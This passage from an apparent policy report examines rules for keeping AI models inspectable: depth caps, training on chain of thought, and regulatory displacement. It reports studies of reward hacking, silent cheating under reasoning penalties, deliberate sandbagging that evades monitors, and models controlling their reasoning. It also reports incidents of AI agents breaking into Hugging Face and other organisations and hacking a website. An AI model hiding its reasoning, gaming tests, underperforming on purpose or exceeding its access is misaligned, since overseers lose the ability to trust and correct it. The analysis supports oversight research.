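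Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct training on the chain of thought. He reported that Astra's control over its reasoning had grown during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. Mowshowitz thinks intelligence explains only part of the decline. Based on Astra's general ability, he would have expected it to solve maths problems of 5 to 9 minutes without writing out its reasoning, so the measured 30.9 minutes is three to six times his estimate. His other possible causes include recurrence, changes in training data and accidental pressure on the chain of thought. But his expected range is a personal estimate, and contamination of the test could explain some of the difference.

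Later evidence supports both sides to some extent. In its November study, OpenAI traced unwritten reasoning to both better initial training and some architectural changes, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) provides further evidence of the link with initial training. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.) But Redwood judges that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly to Astra's decline.

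OpenAI could come closer to an answer by training two smaller models that differ only in whether they loop, and comparing how much each can do without writing out its reasoning. Without such a comparison, outsiders can't tell how much looping is to blame. The trend also extends beyond one model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's December warning, found that some properties that make models monitorable were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

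### A retreat from readable reasoning without a mandate

OpenAI adopted recurrent depth when no law required or banned any architecture. The rules that applied to the company concerned disclosure, and the industry itself advised developers to prefer designs that need written reasoning. Astra therefore shows that a frontier developer may give up some inspectability for performance even when no rule pushes it to.

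Frontier developers now build some looped designs even without a rule. This counts against one version of the backfire claim, in which developers would keep their systems readable if governments left them alone. It also means that a rule could cause more displacement before it did more harm than good.

The episode can't show what OpenAI would have done under a mandate. It might have built Astra without loops and sold a slightly worse or more expensive model. It might also have complied with a depth cap only technically, or moved its most advanced training somewhere the cap didn't apply. Critics predict the last two, and a case without a rule can't prove them wrong. The episode even lends some support to one of their premises. OpenAI had publicly committed to readable reasoning and still found the alternative attractive enough to use a little of it, so readable reasoning evidently has disadvantages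 that developers would like to avoid. Supporters of binding rules start from the same fact when they describe a coordination problem.

Developers seem to have given up little so far to keep models inspectable, however. The published savings from loops are mostly in memory, and OpenAI stayed within twice the depth of a 2023 model, which Mowshowitz thinks it did partly to protect monitoring. Dean Ball, who has expressed doubts about explainability rules and now works at OpenAI, called the alarm over Astra a panic about a false claim. But he concluded that legislation should let independent experts scrutinise developers' architectural decisions and report to the government and the public. These experts could find out what the loops saved OpenAI and how much they added to the model's unwritten reasoning. A regulator would need both figures to set a cap.

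## Whether a frontier model can pass inspection without being understood

A cap on opaque serial depth would make a frontier model write out its longer reasoning, but whether the text accurately reflects that reasoning would depend largely on training. If a developer starts to reward reasoning that looks safe, perhaps because a regulator checks it, the model may learn to write safe-looking text and go on behaving as before. The developer would then comply with the cap while understanding its model less well.

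### Penalising the words instead of the act

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a high score, including cheating. A model asked to repair a program may instead tamper with the tests that check the repair, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Models often write in their reasoning that they are about to do this, so one remedy is to have a monitor read the reasoning during training and deduct points for plans to cheat.

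The remedy can go wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. A model earns 1 point each time the tests pass, which happens 50 per cent of the time if it works honestly and 90 per cent if it cheats. The developer then deducts 1 point for any reasoning that mentions cheating.

| What the model does | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
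| Cheats and writes about it | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training did not favour silent cheating over open cheating until the penalty was added, which made silent cheating score best. If the cheat were hard to carry out without a written plan, and silent cheating succeeded only 30 per cent of the time, honest work would score best, as the developer intended. The penalty therefore fails on cheats that models can easily carry out without written reasoning, and the number of such cheats grows as models learn to do more without writing.

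In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for expressing bad intentions in its reasoning on programming tasks. The model learned to hide the intentions but still cheated at a significant rate. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites this work when it warns that such penalties push models to conceal their intentions "rather than change the underlying behavior".

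Google reports a more recent result in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). It analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on the model's written thoughts. The share of reward hacks that happened silently rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. In a comparable run after Google had removed "thought visibility", the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

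These figures allow a rough estimate of what an overseer would have seen. Suppose the model committed 100 hacks at the start, and the number rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, to 126. Hacks that the model left out of its written reasoning would then have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by about a tenth, although it had risen by about a quarter.

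One small run can't show how strong the effect would be in a frontier model, and researchers haven't found it in every experiment. But it is the same pattern OpenAI found, in another company's model.

### Pressure that developers didn't intend

OpenAI and Anthropic have both trained on written reasoning by mistake. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI reported that the mistake had affected some of its models, though not GPT-5.5. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough such pressure would make models harder to monitor, and it kept its policy of avoiding this kind of training.

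Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for accidentally training against its models' written reasoning several times. Redwood worries that people may wrongly conclude that a model's bad behaviour was unintentional because its reasoning looked innocent. It also worries that if a developer uses an affected model's reasoning to start training the next model, the new model may partly inherit the habit of hiding things. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on written reasoning, so protecting it hadn't been a top priority. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Mowshowitz suggests that these accidents may explain why Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's.

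Korbak and colleagues describe ways that training can put pressure on a model's reasoning even if nobody grades it. The same weights often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also teach it to write reasoning that looks good. A developer can also create pressure by repairing every training exercise in which its monitor catches cheating and then training again, because the cheating that remains will tend to be the kind the monitor misses.

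Reinforcement learning can also make a model easier to monitor. Some researchers had reported this as a "free gift" early in training on problems with checkable answers. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested the claim on several model families and found that the improvement depended strongly on the training data, including how varied it was. A regulator therefore can't judge a model's reasoning by whether, or how much, a developer used reinforcement learning.

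### Readable neurons and hidden features

A rule that required readable internals could run into a similar problem. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic changed the transformer architecture so that each neuron would take part in fewer unrelated tasks and be easier to interpret. The new design made the neurons in a layer compete, with each neuron's input *x* becoming

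*x × softmax(x)*

The softmax function divides a total of 1 among the neurons, with disproportionately large shares going to those with larger inputs, and each input is multiplied by its neuron's share. In a layer of eight neurons, if one has an input of 4 and the rest have 0, the 4 comes out as about 3.5. If an equally strong signal is spread over four neurons, with an input of 2 in each, each 2 comes out as only about 0.44. Training therefore favors giving a feature its own neuron.

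In blind tests, people could quickly find a clear meaning for 60 per cent of the neurons in the redesigned models, compared with 35 per cent in ordinary ones, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. The redesign also hurt performance, which Elhage and colleagues recovered by adding a step that rescales a layer's output. That step can amplify faint signals spread over many neurons, so the network could still use them. The researchers found evidence that the design may have hidden some features this way, making them even harder to find than before.

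They still thought the design was an improvement overall, and it probably was. But an inspector who counted readable neurons would have recorded only the gain. Nobody had trained these models to fool an inspector, yet training still produced models that used features the design discouraged. Post-hoc explanations have a related weakness, since a developer can make them look acceptable without changing how the model decides.

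### How much models control their reasoning

In March 2026 OpenAI published reassuring evidence that models could hardly shape their reasoning when asked, summarised in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

The researchers took problems from five existing tests, on subjects from science to programming, and paired each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase letters. This gave them more than 13,000 tasks. The 13 models tested followed the instruction in between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of their reasoning texts. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, and then kept breaking it.

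In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off. Models had less control the longer they reasoned, and one open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. Using software to search for more effective prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

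OpenAI warned that following harmless instructions was only a stand-in for evading a monitor. It also said that nobody knew why models had so little control over their written reasoning, or whether this would hold for more capable models. Within six months, control had risen sharply. On the same test, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed 1.7 per cent of instructions and Astra followed 60.9 per cent. Mowshowitz points out that the March study had linked more reinforcement learning to less control, whereas Astra's control grew as OpenAI did more reinforcement learning. A regulator that had relied on the March result to approve written reasoning as a permanent safeguard would already have had to reconsider.

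According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for length. But Cheng says that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because OpenAI's test didn't exist yet. Being no worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence of safety.

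A sharp increase in a model's control over its reasoning is a useful warning, because the model probably couldn't deliberately conceal its reasoning without such control. But the increase doesn't show that the model is hiding anything. The model would also have to use its control for that purpose and still complete its task.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning can also be incomplete when nobody has asked the model to hide anything. Researchers usually test for this with planted hints.

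*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models with misleading hints and collected 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The hint was missing from the reasoning in about 12 per cent of these cases and from the final answer, which is the part a user sees, in about 67 per cent. In more than half of all cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, so inspectors who saw only the answers would have missed most of the cases in which the hint appeared in the reasoning.

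Summaries of a model's reasoning may not be enough for inspectors either. When UK AISI tested Astra for OpenAI, it found that up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries it had planned to use in its own monitoring were missing from long simulated cyberattacks. A duty to give inspectors access would therefore have to specify the raw reasoning text.

The 12 per cent figure probably understates how often reasoning leaves out the real cause of an answer. The study looked for keywords from the hint, but reasoning can mention a hint without acknowledging that it affected the answer. Results also vary widely between models and kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that every model family it tested acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. An inspector who tested only hints about breaking rules would overestimate how often models' reasoning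 discloses what influenced their answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review by Fazl Barez and colleagues, describes a case in which a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Its written reasoning included an intermediate result of 0.8. An analysis of the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that would lead to 4. According to the review, models also sometimes make a mistake in their written reasoning and correct it internally without saying so. An auditor who checked each written step for mistakes might therefore object to an error that didn't affect the answer and miss the influence of a hint.

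Planted hints are artificial, but similar gaps appear without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked for these gaps by changing a prompt and checking whether the model's choice changed too. One model chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* and gave the show's fame as its reason, which the study classed as unfaithful. In other cases, the reasoning contained nothing false but left out so much that nobody could have predicted the model's action from it. The study also tested interpretability tools on one small reasoning model and found that they didn't help, which is a problem for anyone who expects such tools to replace written reasoning soon.

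Anthropic also keeps finding unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* reports that the company finds less of it in its more powerful models.

### What monitors still catch

A monitor can be useful even if the model's reasoning is incomplete, as long as enough evidence of misbehaviour remains. Detection rates depend heavily on what the model is doing, whether it is trying to hide that and what the monitor is looking for.

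OpenAI's tests of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test, show all three effects. The company told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and on programming tasks. One monitor read only Astra's reasoning and looked specifically for sandbagging. It did about as well when OpenAI told Astra about the monitoring as when it didn't. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor's performance fell steeply on the knowledge questions, as already described, and it caught nothing on the programming tasks.

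OpenAI also tested the first stage of the monitoring system it uses in practice. OpenAI removed the instruction to underperform from the record, so the monitor had to infer the sandbagging from the model's reasoning and actions.

| Astra's instructions | Caught on knowledge questions | Caught on programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Underperform | Close to 0% | Less than 50% |
| Underperform, with a warning about the monitor | Close to 0% | Less than 50% |
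| Underperform and avoid detection | Close to 0% | 2.1% |

The everyday monitor also caught almost none of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagging on the knowledge questions. The specialised monitor had caught nearly all of it, even when Sol was told to hide it. If a regulator tested Sol with the specialised monitor, the model would pass easily, but the company's everyday monitor would still miss the sandbagging. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* therefore asks developers to report any important differences between the monitor they tested and the one they use.

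Monitors detect misbehaviour much better when it leaves visible traces, as Astra's attacks on the decoy server did. A rule requiring developers to monitor actions would provide some protection against such acts even if the model's reasoning became useless for monitoring.

A model might also distort tests of how easily it can be monitored. OpenAI gave Astra programming tasks that it could complete only by cheating, and told it to be either easier or harder to monitor. Astra's cheating became less visible when it was told to be harder to monitor, but no more visible when it was told to be easier to monitor. The instructions hardly changed Sol's results.

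Astra couldn't raise its score on request, but a model wouldn't need that ability to mislead an inspector. It could pass by reasoning as usual during the inspection and become less open afterwards. OpenAI's test shows that Astra can become less open when told to, though it doesn't show that Astra would do so on its own.

### Which rules create the pressure, and which could forbid it

A rule that made developers publish a model's raw reasoning would probably create the strongest pressure to control how that reasoning looks. If a bank had to send refused applicants everything its model wrote, it would want the text to contain nothing offensive or legally awkward. The easiest way for its supplier to ensure this might be to reward the model in training for reasoning that looked acceptable. Giving access to a few qualified inspectors would create less pressure, because a clumsy sentence wouldn't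 end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

If a developer can keep training a model until it passes an outcome test, there is pressure to train for the test. Disclosure creates a milder form of the same problem, since companies want their published scores to look good. Publishing several different measures makes the scores harder to game. A company that trained its model to score well on faithfulness might still have to report that more harmful acts were getting past its monitor, and readers could see that the two results conflicted.

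An architecture rule such as a depth cap gives developers no reason to train a model's written reasoning to look good, because inspectors check the design and not the text. But developers could still do so for other reasons, so a law meant to protect written reasoning would also need a rule about training.

Such a rule could forbid developers from rewarding or penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, while still letting them use the text as evidence. If a monitor found a plan to cheat, the developer could block the action and investigate, but couldn't use the finding to score the model in training.

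Outsiders can't verify from a finished model what pressures were applied in training, so inspectors would need access to the training code and records, perhaps by working inside the company. The law could also require companies to report accidental breaches. OpenAI's investigation shows that a company can find and publish such mistakes, but one that expected a large fine for every accident might look less carefully.

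A complete ban on training on a model's reasoning could also block useful research. It would prohibit the extra training stage that Bakker and Anwar used to make reasoning easier to monitor, since that stage rewards the model for informative text. Korbak and colleagues think some forms of training on the reasoning might make models much safer, and warn that a firm commitment to avoid such training could rule them out. A better rule might ban the practice by default but allow exceptions for methods that had passed tests with monitors and tasks the developer hadn't used in training.

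Even a well-enforced ban wouldn't stop indirect pressure, such as training a model's answers to look good. To detect that pressure, a regulator would have to compare models' actions with their written reasoning. As Google's analysis of its small run suggests, developers could give a model tasks where cheating can be recognised from the solution alone, and report the share of cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention, before and after each major stage of training. If that share rose from 11 to 36 per cent, the regulator would know that the reasoning had become less informative, even if it contained fewer signs of cheating.

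## Where frontier development could move

Depending on what a rule on design or training covers, a developer could escape it by keeping a model for internal use, building or selling the model in another country, or staying below the size at which the rule applies. Customers could also switch to developers the rule doesn't bind. Any of these shifts would raise total risk only if it made the work more dangerous.

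### Models that stay inside the company

If a law capped the opaque serial depth of every model that a company releases, a developer could still build a looped model far above the cap, never release it, and have it write code and training data for an ordinary transformer. The transformer would pass inspection even though a model with hidden reasoning did much of the company's research.

Nobody has documented a developer keeping a model internal to avoid a rule, but developers often use a model themselves long before the public can. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it.

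Whether the EU's AI Act applies to such models became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations, in both cases during testing. The companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, asking among other things whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

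The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises what lawyers and officials told Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but said it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

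By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This theory is broader than the official's, because a company can fail to assess a risk even if nothing escapes. An inspectability rule would need the broader theory, because if the Act applied only after an escape, a developer could use an unreadable model internally for years without showing it to anyone.

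Pistillo considers the question open but thinks the exemptions are narrower than they look. The exemption for testing ends when a company puts a system into service, which the Act defines to include supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". A separate exemption covers systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo suggests deciding what counts as scientific by borrowing from EU chemicals law, which regulates small, controlled experiments less strictly than research aimed at a product. The exemption would probably cover a small model that researchers train to study deception, but not a model that improves the company's next product.

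On this reading, the Act would cover the looped model in the example once staff in an EU office started using it. If only staff in California used it, it might fall outside the Act because of the words "in the Union". The Act's duties also apply while the company is developing a model it later sells in the EU, so the gap is largest for models it never sells.

US rules differ in how far they reach inside a company.

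| Law or bill | What it does about internal use |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | Requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has government evaluators test models before it |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Gives outside auditors access to records, staff and systems |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Requires approval before release, so a model that stays in-house may not need it |

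Hashim and colleagues add that the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make developers limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer couldn't easily avoid that liability by keeping a model in-house, since an unreleased model can still harm outsiders.

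There is good evidence that unreleased models can be dangerous. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident", as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out. Incidents inside a company can also stay hidden. In May, OpenAI agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. OpenAI officials knew for weeks and kept it quiet, according to a Reuters report cited in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026).

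Keeping a model in-house does prevent outside customers from misusing it. The incidents are evidence that moving work inside a company could make it less safe, but because they happened without an inspectability mandate, they aren't evidence that a mandate would cause developers to move it there.

### Products that reach Europe late

Delayed launches are the best-documented response to European regulation. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, compared the release of 375 language models between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11 per cent (about 41 models) reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7 per cent (about 26) in the UK, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026).

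Euronews (2026) reports that companies blame several EU laws for such delays, including the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest online platforms. But GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* attributes most of the regulatory delays to data protection law and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. However, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission couldn't enforce them until after the study ended. In nine cases, the main cause seems unrelated to regulation.

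British and EU data protection laws are broadly similar, but the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. An inspectability rule might therefore cause fewer delays if developers could tell beforehand whether a model would pass. They could calculate whether a design met a depth cap, but they would have to wait for guidance on a duty to provide "meaningful" oversight.

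The individual cases also mostly concern launches:

- Google's AI Overviews, which put AI-written summaries above search results, arrived in Europe nine months later than in the United States, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.
- Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act.
- Meta paused a plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts in 2024 after Ireland's data protection regulator objected. CEPA, a think tank, reports that Meta then held back a new model from the EU.

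Meta's pause comes closest to a change in development, but it changed what data Meta trained on, not where it built its models. The other companies withheld products from European customers while continuing to develop them elsewhere.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. The Act still applies to Meta, so if it offers a covered model in the EU, it must satisfy the AI Office by other means.

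A late launch in Europe can limit a rule's benefit, but it doesn't make the model more dangerous and can't by itself raise total risk. Europeans go without the model's benefits for a while and also avoid its faults. Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that products that can't comply are "simply not safe to be released on the E.U. market yet".

An architecture rule that capped depth in Europe could lead a developer to sell a compliant model there and a looped model everywhere else. Europeans would get the more inspectable product, but the developer would still build and use the looped one.

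Moving the research itself would be a much bigger step, and nobody has documented a frontier developer doing so to escape an AI rule. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, lists offshore deployment and splitting a model across several systems as hypothetical ways around the Act. The European record is also weak evidence about a US mandate, because American developers can withhold a product from Europe without disrupting their research, whereas a US rule could apply to the offices and data centres where they do most of that research.

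### Customers who switch to another developer

Even if no company relocates, a rule that made American models worse or more expensive might lead customers to switch to models from developers it didn't bind. The most likely alternatives are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese. They are some months behind the best public models and further behind the strongest American models, which the leading companies haven't released.

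How many customers would switch depends partly on how that lead compares with how far an inspectability requirement would set developers back. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and a depth cap sets them back two. They would still be four months ahead, and customers who wanted the best model would have no reason to leave. If the cap set them back a year, the best model would soon be one the cap didn't cover. Customers who care more about price could switch sooner.

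A Chinese open-weight model wouldn't necessarily be harder to inspect. By Redwood Research's count (see the section on frontier models), none of today's open-weight reasoning models would exceed a cap of 34,000 on opaque serial depth. Anyone who runs such a model can also read its raw chain of thought, whereas OpenAI hides its models' raw chains of thought from users.

One Chinese developer, DeepSeek, has even given up some performance for inspectability without being forced to. An early version of its R1 reasoning model mixed languages in its reasoning, which made it hard to read. During training, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, although its tests showed that this slightly reduced performance. The reward put pressure on the language of the chain of thought, not on whether it mentioned cheating, so it probably did little to train the model to hide anything.

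Chinese developers may not keep their models readable. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to prefer written reasoning doesn't bind them. They might also have more to gain from looping layers, which mainly saves memory, because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips. If this conjecture is right, a rule that stopped only American companies from looping their models would leave that advantage to their Chinese rivals.

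A readable model offers little protection if nobody reads its reasoning. A company that sells access to its model can monitor what customers' agents do and cut off a dangerous user. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do neither, and the user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. This hardly matters for an ordinary task such as summarising a contract. But an agent with access to a company's servers could become more dangerous after a switch from a hosted model to an open-weight one, even if the new model's architecture were easier to inspect.

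A government could reduce this kind of displacement by applying its rule to every model that companies sell or host in the country, wherever the developer is based. Cloud companies that offered Chinese models would have to comply, but the rule would be very hard to enforce against people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

### Staying below the threshold

Lawmakers usually exempt smaller developers by setting thresholds for computation, revenue or both. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. California's SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes a federal draft with roughly the same two thresholds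 as California's.

A common estimate of the computation needed to train an ordinary transformer is

*6 × number of weights × number of training tokens*

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just below California's threshold. Training it on 45 trillion tokens takes 1.08 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. A developer that close could stop training early to stay below the threshold, and the model would lose very little ability.

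The largest developers could not easily avoid the requirement by staying below 10²⁶ operations. If a chip costs $2 an hour and does 400 trillion useful operations per second, that much computation costs about $140 million. A developer planning a $25 billion training run, the figure Scott Alexander assumed, would have to cut its computation by more than 99 per cent to stay below the threshold. It would then no longer be building a frontier model, and the risk would probably fall.

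A capable model might still fall below a computation threshold in two ways. First, a developer can train a small model on a large model's output, which takes far less computation than training the large one. If the rule counted only the small model's own training, that model could be more capable than its computation suggests. Second, the estimate of computation assumes that the model uses each weight once per token. A model that runs all its layers four times needs about four times as much computation, so a regulator who worked only from its stored weights would undercount.

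The revenue threshold leaves a more worrying gap, because a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a frontier model while earning almost nothing. SB 53 would impose only some of its duties on that start-up. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to settle which companies to cover as it implements the law.

Nobody has documented a developer shrinking a training run or limiting its revenue to stay below one of these thresholds. For now, the danger is that a law won't cover a capable company because the company falls below a threshold, intentionally or not.

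### What holds developers in place

A developer that refuses to comply can lose access to customers. The European Commission can now restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Losing the EU market could hurt a developer much more than a fine would. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, a quarter of it in the EU, and complying with an architecture rule would cost it $2 billion a year. The largest fine would be $1.2 billion, so the developer would save money by breaking the rule even if it paid that fine every year. Losing the EU market would cost it $10 billion a year in revenue, which would probably make it comply. Moving its research abroad wouldn't help, because the rule would still apply to sales in the EU. But the threat of losing that market wouldn't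 affect a model the developer never intends to sell.

The need for chips also makes it hard for a company to move its frontier research out of the United States. It would need enormous data centres elsewhere, and US export controls could stop it from filling them with advanced chips. The controls are imperfect. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed, and Huang claimed he had not known about it. Smuggling might help a developer already in China, but a well-known American company could hardly equip its new data centres that way.

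Staff might refuse to move, or might object publicly if a company left to build models it couldn't monitor. This hasn't been tested directly, but employees can attract attention. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, with a warning about existential risk, went viral in September. Anthropic's chief executive then called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models. Both companies accepted a limit on development without moving abroad, although a voluntary pledge gave them less reason to leave than a binding rule would.

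Frontier developers are easier to supervise because there are few of them, but each one also matters more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number at roughly five. Suppose each accounts for a fifth of the risk and, as in the first break-even example, a rule cuts covered risk by 30 per cent and raises displaced risk by 50 per cent. Total risk would fall from 1 to 0.86 if one company moved its work beyond the rule's reach, but rise to 1.02 if two did. In reality the companies differ, so one with especially dangerous models could push total risk above 1 by moving alone.

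The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only five companies to cover, government evaluators could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If those evaluators could also inspect models before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, a developer would gain much less by keeping its least readable model in-house.
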